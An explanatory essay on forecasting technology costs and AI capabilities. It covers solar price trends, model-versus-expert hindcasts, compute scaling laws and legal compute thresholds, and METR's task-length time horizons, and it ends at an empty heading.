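In 2013, solar modules cost $0.82 per watt of capacity. Over the previous 33 years, the log price had fallen by 0.10 a year on average, with shocks of 0.15. Extending this trend 17 years gives a median forecast for 2030 of 0.82 × e^(−1.7), or about $0.15 per watt.

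The forecast's uncertainty depends on h + h²/n, which is 17 + 289/33, or 25.8. Multiplying its square root, 5.1, by 0.15 gives a standard deviation of 0.76 in the log price. Farmer and Lafond's adjustment for persistent shocks raises this to 1.03. For modules to cost as much in 2030 as in 2013, the log price would have to be 1.7 above the median forecast, or 1.65 standard deviations. The chance of a price at least that high is about 5%. Without the adjustment it would be about 1%, so a modest change in how the model treats shocks greatly changes the probability of an extreme outcome.

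The 95% range for 2030 is wide, from $0.02 to $1.13, but the same calculation can still give an early warning. Suppose a government must prepare its electricity grid before modules cost less than $0.30. The median forecast reaches that price in 2023, but the model gives a 14% chance that modules will already be that cheap in 2018. If preparations take several years and being late would do serious harm, the government should take that 14% chance into account.

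### Trend models against expert panels

In an expert elicitation, researchers ask specialists for probability distributions over future costs, often under different levels of research funding. Meng, Way and colleagues (2021) compared such forecasts for six energy technologies with forecasts from models based on Moore's and Wright's laws, in *Comparing expert elicitation and model-based probabilistic technology cost forecasts*. They made the model forecasts from several starting years and checked both kinds of forecast against actual costs in 2019.

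The models' 90% ranges (5th to 95th percentile) contained the 2019 cost "much more often" than the experts' did. The models' medians were also closer to the actual cost for five of the six technologies, according to *Recent technology cost forecasts underestimate the pace of technological change*, a summary from the Italian climate research centre CMCC that includes comments from the study's researchers.

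The experts' ranges were probably too narrow. In Meng and colleagues' forecasts of 2030 costs for ten technologies, the experts generally gave narrower ranges than the models. The volunteers who forecast COVID-19 cases in Germany and Poland also gave ranges that were too narrow. A random-walk model avoids some of this overconfidence because the width of its range depends on how much costs have fluctuated in the past, rather than on the surprises an expert can imagine.

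However, both methods made a more serious error, producing median forecasts above the actual 2019 cost for five of the six technologies. Meng and colleagues think that government policies, along with social and market forces, had changed the whole energy sector in ways that neither past data nor expert opinion captured. Because these forces affected all the technologies at once, the comparison provides much less evidence than six independent tests would. The forecasts also covered no more than ten years, and some of the experts' ranges included the actual cost. The researchers therefore warn against concluding that models outperform experts in most cases.

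Wind power shows that experts and trend formulas can both fail when the pace of cost decline changes. Berkeley Lab, a US national laboratory, surveyed wind experts in 2015. Within about five years, costs had fallen below even the experts' low estimates, which they had given a 10% chance. The learning rate for onshore wind over those years was 35–46%, two to four times the long-term trend. A Wright's law forecast using the long-term rate would also have underestimated how fast costs fell.

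Expert cost forecasts can be too low or too high. Farmer and Lafond note that for several decades, forecasts of the cost of nuclear power in the United States were too low by a factor of about three. Specialists may have an interest in promoting their own technology, which would make them too optimistic. In the review *Informed investments in clean energy technologies*, Trancik, Baker and colleagues (2025) discuss the opposite possibility, that experts dwell on obstacles and underestimate the combined effect of many small improvements. Since either bias could dominate, always shifting expert forecasts in the same direction would not reliably correct them. Trancik, Baker and colleagues say that early comparisons favour data-driven models over experts, but they call for tests on more data.

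### Method and time horizon

In *An examination of factors affecting accuracy in technology forecasts*, Fye, Charbonneau and colleagues (2013) examined nine attributes of past forecasts about many kinds of technology and found that only the method and the time horizon had a statistically significant effect on accuracy. They also found that forecasts were as likely to put an event too early as too late, so the underestimates of progress in clean energy may not be typical of other fields.

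Carie Mullins, who co-wrote the study, also wrote a 2012 review for the US Department of Defense. According to New Space Economy's *BryceTech Forecasting Retrospective Analysis and What It Says About Predicting Technology* (2026), the review found that quantitative trend methods predicted the timing of events better than opinion did. The method may not have caused the difference, because forecasters can only extrapolate a trend where one exists, and technologies with a clear trend are probably easier to predict by any method.

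Judgement can also do well in such fields. In 1967, Herman Kahn and Anthony Wiener listed 100 innovations that they thought very likely by the end of the century. Albright (2002) reviewed the list in *What can past technology forecasts tell us about the future?* and found that fewer than half had arrived in time, but that about 80% of the forecasts about computers and communication were correct. Fye and colleagues likewise found that forecasts about computers and robots were more accurate than others, though they could not tell why from their data. Steady improvement in electronics may have helped human forecasters as much as it would have helped a formula.

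### Experts who rate the technology instead of its cost

A new technology has no long record to extrapolate, so forecasters often have to rely on experts. *Experience rates of current and future geothermal power technologies* describes a method that Sievert and colleagues developed in 2024 to make the experts' task easier. Experts rate how complex a technology's components are and how much each installation needs customising. The researchers then look up the learning rates of existing technologies with similar ratings and use those rates to project costs.

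Sievert and colleagues checked the method against cost records for onshore wind, solar panels and concentrated solar power, which uses mirrors to collect heat. The projected ranges overlapped 83–100% with actual costs. That is encouraging, but the outcomes were already known, and a wide range overlaps more easily than a narrow one. A comparable approach in AI might be to ask biologists how much a model helps with each step of making a weapon, then extrapolate with a formula.

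### Survivors, sudden changes and missing units

The technologies in these hindcasts are not a random sample. Nagy and colleagues required at least ten consecutive years of data on both cost and production, which excludes products that failed early or that nobody tracked. Farmer and Lafond started with 66 technologies and dropped the 13 whose costs had not clearly fallen, including nuclear power. They used each technology's full record to decide, so their hindcasts included only technologies that had turned out to improve, which a forecaster at the time could not have identified in advance. The researchers checked that their results held when they removed half the technologies at random, but this check cannot detect bias in the original selection.

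In *The need for better statistical testing in data-driven energy technology modeling*, Baumgartner, Way and colleagues criticise other technology forecasts for this kind of data selection, overfitting and arbitrary assumptions. One such assumption is whose production to count in Wright's law. Suppose the learning rate is 20%, and cumulative production doubles worldwide but quadruples in one country. Costs in that country should fall by 20% if its manufacturers learn equally from everyone, and by 36% if they learn only from each other. *The structure of technological learning*, a study of electrolysers, which produce hydrogen from water, found that reasonable choices like these lead to very different projections even with the same learning rate.

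Trends also change. *From Sputnik to Starship* applied Wright's law to the cost of space launches and found that the learning rate increased around 2010. Its central scenario assumes that payload to orbit keeps growing by 13.3% a year, the 2010–2025 average, and predicts that launch costs will fall from about $3,800 per kilogram to $300 in 2040. A forecast that fitted the same law to launches before 2010 would have predicted much slower progress. Farmer and Lafond's error ranges partly allow for such breaks, because their hindcasts include some. But those ranges reflect how often trends broke in the past, and AI that speeds up its own development could make breaks more common.

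Costs are also easier to measure consistently than dangerous AI abilities, which have no natural unit and whose tests keep changing. A kilowatt-hour of electricity was the same product in 1980 as in 2020. Televisions were not, and Farmer and Lafond regard such changes in quality as a constant problem for cost data.

Finally, an AI developer may have very little data. If it has run the same test on four generations of models, it has only three past changes. The expected squared error in Farmer and Lafond's formula is then infinite, because three changes are too few to estimate the size of the shocks reliably. A 95% range for the next model would extend about five times the estimated K on either side of the forecast, compared with about twice K for a record as long as that of solar modules. Farmer and Lafond could forecast from short records with some confidence because they had checked the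 method on dozens of other technologies. No comparable collection of long records exists yet for dangerous AI abilities. Trancik and colleagues advise against making a quantitative forecast when its uncertainty cannot be reliably estimated, and recommend spreading investment across the available options until better information arrives.

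## Predicting AI capability from training compute

A developer with only a few generations of models has too short a record to extrapolate safely, but it can produce more data cheaply by training small models. If performance follows a formula as training compute increases, the developer can use a few dozen small runs to predict the result of a large one before it starts. Forecasting danger this way takes three steps: using compute to estimate how well a model will predict text, using that estimate to forecast test scores, and using test scores to forecast real-world harm. Researchers have tested the first step extensively, the second in part and the third hardly at all.

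### From compute to prediction loss

Language models learn by predicting the next token of a text, and loss measures how badly a model does this. If the model gives the correct token probability p, its loss on that token is −ln p, and researchers average this over many tokens. A model that always gives the correct token a 10% chance has a loss of 2.3, and one that always gives it a 20% chance has a loss of 1.6.

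As training compute C increases, loss falls along a power law:

L(C) = E + A C^(−α)

E is the loss that remains however much compute a developer uses, because text is partly unpredictable. Developers estimate E, A and α from smaller models. If α is 0.05, each tenfold increase in compute cuts the loss above E by 11%. According to iohanngrig's *The scaling hypothesis*, Jared Kaplan and colleagues found in 2020 that power laws described loss over seven orders of magnitude (factors of ten).

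This regularity depends on keeping the training recipe the same. According to Beren (2026), in *Scaling is Subtler than it Seems*, the clean laws hold only when developers vary model size and the amount of text, but draw all the text from the same mix of sources and measure loss on that mix. The AI researcher Sara Hooker writes in *On the Limitations of Compute Thresholds as a Governance Strategy* (2024) that many published scaling laws are based on fewer than 100 models.

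### From loss to test scores

Test scores usually follow an S-shaped curve as models improve. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, fitted such a curve to 1,324 scores from 179 models on 38 benchmarks:

score = 1 / (1 + e^(−s(M − D)))

M is the model's general capability, D is the benchmark's difficulty and s sets how steep the curve is. A model whose capability equals the difficulty scores 50%. Capability rose roughly linearly with the logarithm of training compute, so each tenfold increase in compute raises capability by about the same amount.

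The flat start of the curve is a serious problem for early warning. Suppose a small model scores 2% on a dangerous task and one with ten times the compute scores 5%. An S-curve through these points reaches 50% after a further 1,300-fold increase in compute. If the second model had scored 8%, the curve would reach 50% after a 50-fold increase. On a test with 100 questions, the difference between 5% and 8% could easily be luck.

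Scores can also jump while the underlying ability improves smoothly. A model that gets each step of a ten-step task right 70% of the time completes the whole task 3% of the time. At 90% per step, it completes the task 35% of the time. Heim and Koessler note in *Training Compute Thresholds* (2024) that a smoother measure, such as accuracy per step in this example, might predict these jumps, but that the right measure is hard to find.

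### Forecasts for models left out of the fit

OpenAI made the best-known early forecast of this kind. In 2023 it reported that it had predicted some of GPT-4's performance, including its success on a set of programming problems, from models trained with at most a thousandth of the compute. The forecast succeeded on selected measures, and OpenAI controlled the whole training process.

Schaeffer, Levi and colleagues (2025), in *Pretraining Scaling Laws for Generative Evaluations of Language Models*, examined how far such forecasts can reach. They used Pythia, a family of eight openly available models with 14 million to 12 billion parameters, and tested versions saved at several points in training. Each version attempted 128 grade-school maths problems and 128 competition problems many times. The researchers then fitted a formula with the same shape as the one for loss:

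−ln(pass rate) = E + A C^(−α)

The pass rate is the chance of solving a problem at least once in a given number of attempts. To test the formula, the researchers fitted it only to models below a compute limit, then predicted the pass rate of the model trained with the most compute (2.2 × 10²² FLOP). On the grade-school problems, forecasts were reliable if the fit included models with at least about a hundredth of that model's compute. The typical error in −ln(pass rate) was then about 10%, which for a true pass rate of 5% corresponds to a forecast between about 4% and 7%. When the fit included only smaller models, the errors grew and the fitted constants became unstable. Formulas based on model size and amount of training text, or on the probability a model assigned to correct written solutions, were about equally accurate.

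Forecasting across a hundredfold range of compute would be useful in practice. Heim and Koessler put the computing cost of a 10²⁶ FLOP run at about $70 million, so a run with a hundredth of the compute would cost about $700,000. But the largest Pythia run used less than a four-thousandth of 10²⁶ FLOP, and the same range may not hold at that scale. The fitted formula also implied that a Pythia model with unlimited compute would solve only about 14% of the grade-school problems on the first attempt, while newer models solve nearly all of them. The limit came from Pythia's recipe, so if a developer changes its recipe with each generation, a formula fitted to one generation may not apply to the next.

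Zhang, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *Prescriptive Scaling Reveals the Evolution of Language Model Capabilities*, allowed for differences in training recipes by estimating the scores attainable with a given amount of compute. They collected results for about 7,000 models on six benchmarks and fitted an S-curve to the 98th percentile of scores at each level of compute. At 10²⁴ FLOP, for example, the fitted score was 83% for following instructions, 54% for hard maths problems and 42% for graduate-level science questions. A high percentile is more useful than an average for deciding which models to examine, because the concern is how capable a model might be.

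The researchers fitted the ceiling to models from one period and tested it on models from the next. On four of the six benchmarks, the share of new models below the ceiling was within two percentage points of the intended 98%. That test is lenient, since a ceiling set much too high would cover every model and still miss by only two points. A second measure also penalised the distance between the ceiling and the scores. On that measure, the S-curve's error was about 21% lower than that of a single ceiling used at every level of compute. Accounting for compute therefore improved the predictions, but by less than the coverage results suggest.

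On hard maths, newer models kept exceeding the old ceiling. The main comparison also covered only levels of compute that appeared in both periods, so it shows that the relationship between compute and scores can last from one period to the next, but not that it holds for models larger than any trained so far.

### From test scores to danger

Neither study tested dangerous abilities. Moving from a maths score to a judgement about weapons requires a second forecasting model, and many of the factors it would need to include are not properties of the AI system. Among these factors, Heim and Koessler list the number and skill of potential attackers, whether AI helps defenders more than attackers, and how well society can cope with an attack. Hooker points out that two AI systems can use the same compute but pose different risks because only one has had safety training.

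The only compute threshold aimed at a specific danger, President Biden's 10²³ threshold for biological models, performed poorly early on. Hooker notes that the protein model xTrimoPGLM exceeded it sixfold without clearly presenting more risk than earlier models.

Errors also accumulate along the chain. If each of the three steps has a correlation of 0.8 and their errors are unrelated, the correlation between compute and danger is 0.51 (0.8³), so compute explains only about a quarter of the variation in danger. Measuring the last step properly would require trials like Anthropic's weapons-planning exercise on a series of models of different sizes, which would cost far more than running a benchmark.

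### Why a fixed compute threshold drifts

Ho and colleagues estimate how fast better algorithms and training data reduce the compute needed for a given capability. They write capability as

M = k ln C + b

where k is the gain from extra compute and b rises as training methods improve. Among leading models, b rose by about 0.297 a year. A developer can therefore reach the same capability a year later with ln C lower by 0.297/k. With k at 0.168, the reduction is 1.77, which means about six times less compute (e^1.77). The researchers estimated k from three generations of Meta's Llama models. Using only Llama 2 would give a fourfold reduction and using only Llama 3.1 a twentyfold one.

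Other estimates differ partly because they measure different things. Gundlach's *Measuring the Dark Energy of AI Progress* holds data and model size fixed, which excludes gains from better training text. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* relies on a 2024 study of algorithms. *The least understood driver of AI progress*, published by Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI trends, gives a personal best guess that includes data and later stages of training. *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year*, from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that works on AI risk, looks at the model that reached each level of capability with the least training compute.

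| Source | Yearly fall in compute needed | Time for a tenfold fall |
|---|---|---|
| Gundlach | 1.6-fold | 4.9 years |
| *International AI Safety Report 2026* | 2- to 6-fold | 1.3 to 3.3 years |
| Ho and colleagues | 6-fold (range 1 to 50) | 1.3 years |
| Epoch AI | 10-fold (80% range 2 to 50) | 1 year |
| MIRI | 60-fold | 7 months |

Suppose a dangerous ability requires 10²⁵ FLOP today. Two years from now it would require 10²³ at Epoch AI's central rate, 2.5 × 10²⁴ at the low end of its range and 4 × 10²¹ at the high end. A regulator could lower the threshold on a schedule, but this range is too wide to determine the schedule. *The Closing Window* (2026) warns that if progress continues, someone might eventually train a catastrophically dangerous model on a single consumer chip, and regulating compute would probably become infeasible.

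The drift may be slower for small developers. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) argues that many measured gains come from using more compute with a few methods that work best at large scale. According to Epoch AI, the paper's experiments found that switching from an older design to the transformer, the basis of modern language models, cut the compute needed 6.3-fold at 10¹⁵ FLOP and 26-fold at 3 × 10¹⁶. A developer with little compute would miss the largest reductions. However, the paper extrapolates across five orders of magnitude, from experiments of at most 10¹⁸ FLOP to models of 10²³, well beyond the two over which Schaeffer and colleagues found forecasts of test scores reliable.

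Reasoning models also weaken the link between training compute and capability, because they work through a problem before they answer, using extra compute that doesn't count towards training. Repeated attempts have a similar effect. A model that solves a problem in 5% of attempts will solve it at least once in 20 attempts 64% of the time, if the attempts are independent. *The Price of Progress* (2025) found that the price of reaching a given benchmark score fell five- to tenfold a year, so more people can afford to use compute in these ways.

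Before reasoning models appeared, Heim and Koessler estimated that improvements made after the main training run could raise capability as much as using 5 to 20 times the training compute. They still recommended counting only the main run's compute, since later fine-tuning typically added about 1%. That advice is now outdated because developers put much more compute into training models to reason. Ho and colleagues extrapolated capability from September 2024 and slightly underestimated the following year's progress. Every model that advanced the frontier that year was a reasoning model.

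Distillation passes ability from a large "teacher" model to a small "student" model by training the student on the teacher's outputs. Epoch AI cites DistilBERT as an early example, which kept 97% of its teacher's capabilities with about 3% of the compute. At that ratio, a model trained with 10²⁶ FLOP could have a student trained with 3 × 10²⁴, below the EU's main threshold. The student benefits from the teacher's training compute, but its own total may not include it.

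### How many models will pass the legal thresholds

Growing budgets push more models above a threshold, even though better methods let capable models stay below it. *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* (Kumar and Manning, 2025) forecasts how many publicly released models will pass the two main legal thresholds. It projects total AI computation, sets aside a share for training and divides that share among models of different sizes according to past patterns. The table gives the median forecasts and 90% ranges.

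| By the end of | Above 10²⁵ FLOP | Above 10²⁶ FLOP |
|---|---|---|
| 2025 | 45 (32–64) | 7 (3–11) |
| 2026 | 77 (51–119) | 24 (12–38) |
| 2027 | 117 (76–201) | 47 (27–81) |
| 2028 | 165 (103–306) | 81 (45–148) |

Epoch AI's *How many AI models will exceed compute thresholds?* (2025) makes a similar forecast of about 30 notable models above 10²⁶ FLOP by the start of 2027 and more than 200 by 2030. For 2027, its conservative scenario gives 10 models and its aggressive scenario gives 80. The agreement between the two median forecasts only modestly supports either one, because both use Epoch AI's database.

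Both forecasts also rest partly on human judgement. Kumar and Manning had two estimates of how fast computation grows, 3.4-fold and 6.3-fold a year, and chose to give the lower one three times the weight. Epoch AI asked 13 of its staff for forecasts and checked that its scenarios roughly agreed with their average. When Kumar and Manning tested their model on 2020 to 2023, its 90% ranges contained every actual count, but they had based the model's settings on largely the same years.

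Even counting existing models requires estimation, because many developers do not disclose their training compute. Epoch AI's list of models to about mid-2025 has 33 above 10²⁵ FLOP and another 22 that might be. When developers publish too little, Epoch AI can estimate compute from benchmark scores, with an average error of a factor of 2.2. In one check, this method put Qwen-2.5 72B above the EU threshold of 10²⁵ FLOP, at 1.5 × 10²⁵, when the true figure was below it, at 7.9 × 10²⁴. Epoch AI does not use the method for reasoning models.

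A threshold could instead be set relative to the largest training run. Kumar and Manning expect 14 to 16 new models a year within one order of magnitude of the largest run, which would give a regulator a steady workload. But the threshold would rise as the compute needed for a given dangerous ability fell. If the largest runs grow fivefold a year and the compute needed for that ability falls perhaps sixfold, the threshold would be 30 times higher relative to the compute needed after one year.

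### The dispute over compute as a first filter

Heim and Koessler defend using training compute to decide which models to examine. Developers know it early, and cloud providers can check it without seeing the model's design or data. With a given method, cutting compute to stay under a threshold usually makes the model less capable. A threshold also spares developers who cannot afford large training runs. Heim and Koessler compare the threshold to US environmental assessments, in which a certain concentration of a contaminant leads to a closer study. They think passing a compute threshold should lead to notification and testing, plus at most a few precautionary safeguards that the developer can drop if tests show they are unnecessary.

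Hooker objects that the models below the threshold may be the ones that need examining. Llama-3 8B easily outperforms Falcon 180B, which has more than 20 times as many parameters. On one public leaderboard, the best score among models with up to 13 billion parameters rose from about 39% to 77% in two years. Hooker also notes that no government has explained why it chose 10²⁵ or 10²⁶ over another number.

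The comparisons of small and large models are weaker evidence against using compute to predict capability than they appear, because they measure size in parameters. Training a model with 8 billion parameters on 15 trillion tokens uses as much compute as training one with 176 billion parameters on about 680 billion tokens. Small models have improved partly because developers train them for longer, and the extra training counts toward a compute threshold.

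Zhang and colleagues also found that the advantage of size depends on the task. They estimated that by the end of the period their data covered, the best models with 13 billion parameters could reach 94% on hard maths problems but only 52% on a broad test of knowledge, where larger models stayed ahead. If a danger depends mainly on specialist knowledge, size may remain a good guide for longer than it does for reasoning.

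*Abandon compute thresholds at your peril*, an article in the AI publication Transformer, also defends the filter, arguing that the most advanced language models have consistently been those trained with the most compute, so new dangers will probably appear in them first. The article dates from the GPT-4 era, and reasoning models have since made its argument less certain. The argument also supports a compute threshold only as a warning that an ability is about to appear, because once smaller models can reach the same ability, the threshold no longer shows who has it.

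Hooker would replace fixed thresholds with an index that combines several measures of risk, and examine the top 5 to 10% of models each year. The index would track risk more closely, but some of its measures require a finished model. Heim and Koessler reply that a first filter has to work early, so it cannot currently rely on capability tests or numbers of users. The two proposals fit different stages, with compute used to choose which training runs to watch and an index used to choose which finished models need more study.

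For a compute threshold, missing a dangerous model is a much worse mistake than flagging a harmless one. The developer of a harmless model above the threshold has to run some unnecessary tests, but a dangerous model below it may get no tests unless a regulator can select it on other grounds, as the European Commission can. Passing the threshold is therefore a good reason to start testing a model, though staying below it is poor evidence of safety.

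### A timeline built on compute

In 2020, Ajeya Cotra used compute to forecast when AI might transform the economy. Cotra estimated how much computation it would take to train an AI system that could do this, then projected when falling hardware prices, better algorithms and growing budgets would make that amount affordable. The estimates came from comparisons with biology and ranged from about 10²⁴ FLOP, for what a human brain performs as a person grows up, to about 10⁴¹, for the whole of evolution. Cotra had to judge how much weight to give each one.

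Cotra's median forecast was around 2050. Two years later, she moved it to about 2040. Readers could substitute their own weights, but they had no way to tell from the formula which biological comparison was right.

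## Extrapolating the length of tasks AI can complete

Forecasters can also extrapolate performance by date, without using training compute. The best-known example is the trend in METR's time horizon, which is the length of task, measured by how long it takes a human, that an AI completes with 50% success. The longest horizon among AI models rose from about two seconds in 2019 to about five hours in November 2025. Reanalyses of the same data have changed estimates of individual horizons a lot and of the doubling time much less, although the doubling time also depends on which years and tasks the analyst includes.

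### How METR measures a time horizon

Kwa, West and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*, introduced the method, which has five steps:

1. Skilled professionals attempt tasks in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. A task's length is the geometric mean of the times of those who succeed.
2. Each AI attempts the same tasks, about eight times each, and a program scores every attempt as a success or a failure.
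3. The researchers fit a logistic curve to the AI's success rate against the logarithm of task length.
4. The length at which the curve passes through 50% is the AI's time horizon.
5. The researchers fit a straight line to the logarithm of the horizons against the models' release dates. The slope gives the doubling time.

The original 170 tasks ran from one second to 30 hours. One three-second task was to pick out the shell script from four file names. A nine-minute task was to fix a bug in the input files of a molecular simulation, and an eight-hour task was to speed up a tool for testing trading strategies by a factor of 30. People made more than 800 timed attempts, totaling 2,529 hours.

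The curve in the third step is

p = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^β)

where p is the chance of success, t is the task's length, h is the horizon and β sets how quickly success falls as tasks get longer. With a horizon of 60 minutes and a β of 0.86, an AI succeeds on 80% of 12-minute tasks, 50% of one-hour tasks and 23% of four-hour tasks. Its 80% horizon is therefore a fifth as long as its 50% horizon, which is typical of the models that Kwa and colleagues tested.

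The horizon grew from two seconds for GPT-2, released in 2019, to 110 minutes for o3, released in 2025. It doubled 11.7 times in a little over six years, or once every 6.3 months. The line fitted to all the leading models gave a doubling time of 207 days, just under seven months, with a 95% interval of 166 to 240 days.

Kwa and colleagues were more confident in the slope of the trend than in any single model's horizon. Tasks that take people the same amount of time vary widely in how hard they are for AI. If the suite happens to contain ones that are easy for AI, every model's horizon comes out too long by a similar factor, which raises the whole line without making it steeper.

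The horizon measures task difficulty and is a poor guide to how long an AI can work unattended. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* notes that AI agents usually finish tasks several times faster than people. A 50% horizon describes the success rate across tasks of that length, and the rate on individual tasks can be very different. On tasks close to its horizon, GPT-5 always succeeded at about a third, always failed at another third and had mixed results on the rest.

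### The doubling time shortens

In January 2026, METR re-estimated the trend with 228 tasks, raising the number that take people eight hours or more from 14 to 31. The doubling time since 2019 stayed at 196 days, but it was 131 days for models released since 2023 and 89 days for those released since 2024. In November, METR added tasks far longer than any in the original suite and estimated a doubling time of 3.6 months. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, warn that measurement is also becoming more difficult.

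The table extends each rate for thirteen months from a horizon of five hours in November 2025.

| Estimate | Basis | Doubling time | Horizon in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| March 2025 | Models since 2019 | 7 months | 18 hours |
| January 2026 | Models since 2023, more tasks | 4.3 months | 41 hours |
| January 2026 | Models since 2024, more tasks | 2.9 months | 110 hours |
| November 2026 | Much longer tasks | 3.6 months | 61 hours |

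If a rule required stronger safeguards at a horizon of 40 hours, a developer would have expected to reach it in August 2027 using the first rate, or in October 2026 using the November rate. The forecast for a longer horizon changes even more. Kwa and colleagues' extrapolation reached a working month (167 hours) between mid-2028 and mid-2031, while a doubling time of 3.6 months gives May 2027.

The later estimates agree more closely than they appear to in the table. METR's 95% interval for the doubling time since 2023 was 107 to 161 days, which gives a task length of 27 to 65 hours for December 2026. The November figure falls inside that range. The January re-estimate left the trend since 2019 unchanged, so most of the difference between doubling times of seven and four months comes from the choice of start date.

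The choice of tasks explains the rest. With the old tasks, the doubling time since 2023 was 165 days. The new tasks cut the horizons of two versions of GPT-4 by 35% and 57% and raised GPT-5's by 55%, which made the trend steeper. METR thinks the new tasks probably come from a slightly different range of difficulty. Kwa and colleagues found that the horizon doubled about every 70 days on another set of software problems, SWE-bench Verified, compared with 143 days on their own tasks for models from 2024. The measured doubling time therefore depends on the tasks used as well as on progress in AI.

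### A forecast that looked too low within two months

On 14 January 2026, Ajeya Cotra forecast that the longest horizon at the end of the year would be 24 hours, with a 20% chance of less than about 15 hours and a 20% chance of more than about 40. Cotra (2026) explains in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* that the long-run trend implied somewhat less than 20 hours, but Cotra raised the figure because recent growth might have been faster. Extrapolating the trend since 2023 with METR's old tasks gives 26 hours, which is close to Cotra's forecast.

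In February, METR measured Claude Opus 4.6's time horizon at about 12 hours. Claude Opus 4.5, released two and a half months before it, had a horizon of about five hours. The horizon had gone through more than half of the doublings in Cotra's median forecast in less than a fifth of the forecast period. The median would be right only if the horizon doubled just once more in the remaining ten months.

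Cotra did not take the 12-hour estimate literally, because the 95% interval ran from 5.3 to 66 hours. The results on individual tasks were more persuasive. METR had 19 software tasks that it thought would take people more than eight hours, and Opus 4.6 solved 14 of them at least some of the time. By early March, Cotra expected a horizon of more than 100 hours by the end of the year, if anyone could measure it.

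Forecasters have also erred by expecting faster growth. Greenblatt (2025), in *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)*, recalled reasonably compelling arguments for very fast progress in 2025, which might have meant an eight-hour horizon by that August. GPT-5, released that month, had a horizon of a little over two hours. Growth had sped up, with a doubling time of about 135 days in 2025 compared with 185 in 2024, but there was no large jump. Both forecasts depended on whether a recent acceleration was real and would last, which neither forecaster could determine by fitting the line more carefully.

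### Running out of hard tasks

The interval for Opus 4.6 was so wide because the suite had few tasks the model could not do. To estimate the task length at which an AI succeeds half the time, researchers need both tasks it usually completes and tasks it usually fails. If it solves nearly everything, they can tell that its horizon is long but not how long. In May 2026, METR added a warning that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable with its existing tasks. Almost all of Cotra's 15-to-40-hour range was therefore too long for the suite to measure reliably.

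The series then stopped for six months, until the November update. At a doubling time of 3.6 months, horizons would have more than tripled in that time. A developer whose rule depended on a measured horizon of 40 hours would have had no reliable measurement when the rule was most likely to matter.

Adding long tasks takes a lot of human time. METR typically collects about four human attempts per task, so ten 100-hour tasks would take 4,000 hours, well over the total for the original suite. Researchers often estimate the times instead. Of the 31 long tasks in the January suite, people had completed only five under timed conditions.

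The newest tasks also include work that a program cannot score. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), a summary of a report in MIT Technology Review, says that METR asked AI models to design new evaluations and that its staff judged none of them useful. The models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. These results matter for forecasts of automated AI research, which involves deciding what to work on as well as writing code.

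### How much the analyst's choices matter

In March 2026, METR tested other ways of analysing the same data after correcting an error in its statistical model that had inflated recent horizons by up to about a fifth. The 12-hour horizon estimated for Opus 4.6 was the most sensitive to the choice of method because it was closest to the length of the longest tasks in the suite.

| Change to the analysis | Effect on Opus 4.6's horizon |
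|---|---|
| Other reasonable success curves | Up to 35% lower |
| Private tasks only | 40% lower |
| Cap on task length at eight hours | 10–15% lower |
| Correction for errors in task lengths | Roughly 25–40% lower, very uncertain |

Failures on easy tasks can lengthen an AI's estimated horizon. The logistic curve predicts almost certain success on very short tasks, so when an AI fails a few of them, the best fit is a flatter curve, which falls to 50% at a longer task length. When METR changed the data so that Opus 4.6 succeeded at every task shorter than 15 minutes, the model's estimated horizon fell from 12 hours to nine, even though its performance was strictly better.

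Errors in task lengths also tend to inflate the longest horizons. METR found that 80% of its staff's estimates were within a factor of four of the true length. The tasks with the longest recorded times are disproportionately ones whose lengths METR overestimated, so the most capable models are credited with completing longer tasks than they did.

A differently shaped curve can give similar results. *Human vs Machine Mathematical Difficulty on Project Euler* (2026) used a public collection of mathematical programming problems to compare METR's logistic curve with one in which AI success decays exponentially with the time humans need. The two curves ranked AI models in nearly the same order and gave horizons of similar magnitude.

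*Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, November 2026) found that uncertainty in human times changed the doubling time by less than 10% in every version of the analysis. The horizons were much less stable. Counting failed human attempts raised them by 28–47%, and a systematic error as large as the typical difference between people would raise or lower them by a factor of 2.3.

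This supports Kwa and colleagues' greater confidence in the slope. But if METR gave harder tasks to stronger professionals, the recorded lengths of those tasks are too short, and the horizon has been growing faster than the chart shows. ErnestScribbler could not test for this without more data from METR. The check also kept METR's tasks, so it does not cover the changes in doubling time that came from replacing them.

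### Equal steps that are not equally hard

On METR's chart, an increase from 3 to 30 minutes looks the same as one from 30 minutes to five hours, because both are tenfold. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Nguyen and Fithian, 2026) found that the first increase is much easier to achieve. The paper reanalysed data on 228 tasks and 26 AI models using a flexible curve, and estimated each task's difficulty from which models solved it. Difficulty rose fairly steadily with the logarithm of the time humans take, except between 2 and 30 minutes, where it was almost flat.

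The flexible curve also predicted success on held-out tasks better than a straight line did. The improvement came mainly from GPT-4-era models, which had horizons of 2 to 15 minutes. At that level, a small gain in ability could greatly increase a model's estimated horizon. The two statisticians do not dispute that horizons have grown exponentially, and their estimates for the strongest models are nearly the same as METR's.

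The finding matters more for the longer tasks that METR is now adding, because difficulty could flatten or steepen there as well. If tasks of 40 to 400 hours are about equally hard for AI, perhaps because long projects break into shorter pieces, horizons will rise sharply after a modest improvement. A rule with a cutoff in that range would then trigger soon after the rule with the next-lowest cutoff. If difficulty rises steeply instead, the horizon could stall while models keep improving.

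Nguyen and Fithian also estimated each model's ability directly, without converting it to human time. After rescaling, these estimates matched METR's published horizons almost perfectly. Nguyen and Fithian suggest that METR may have been measuring general ability on its tasks, with hours as a convenient way to express it. Hours are attractive for a rule because a regulator can interpret "a week of work" but not an ability score of 1.7.

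Lewis (2026) makes a broader objection in *General capability—and capabilities generally—have no good y-axis*. Saying that AI is improving exponentially or slowing down requires a scale on which every unit is the same amount of improvement, just as every degree Celsius is the same change in temperature. No measure of AI has such a scale. A developer can still use the horizon to predict when AI will complete week-long tasks, but a straight line on the chart does not show that danger is growing steadily.

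### Curves that agree on the past and disagree about the future

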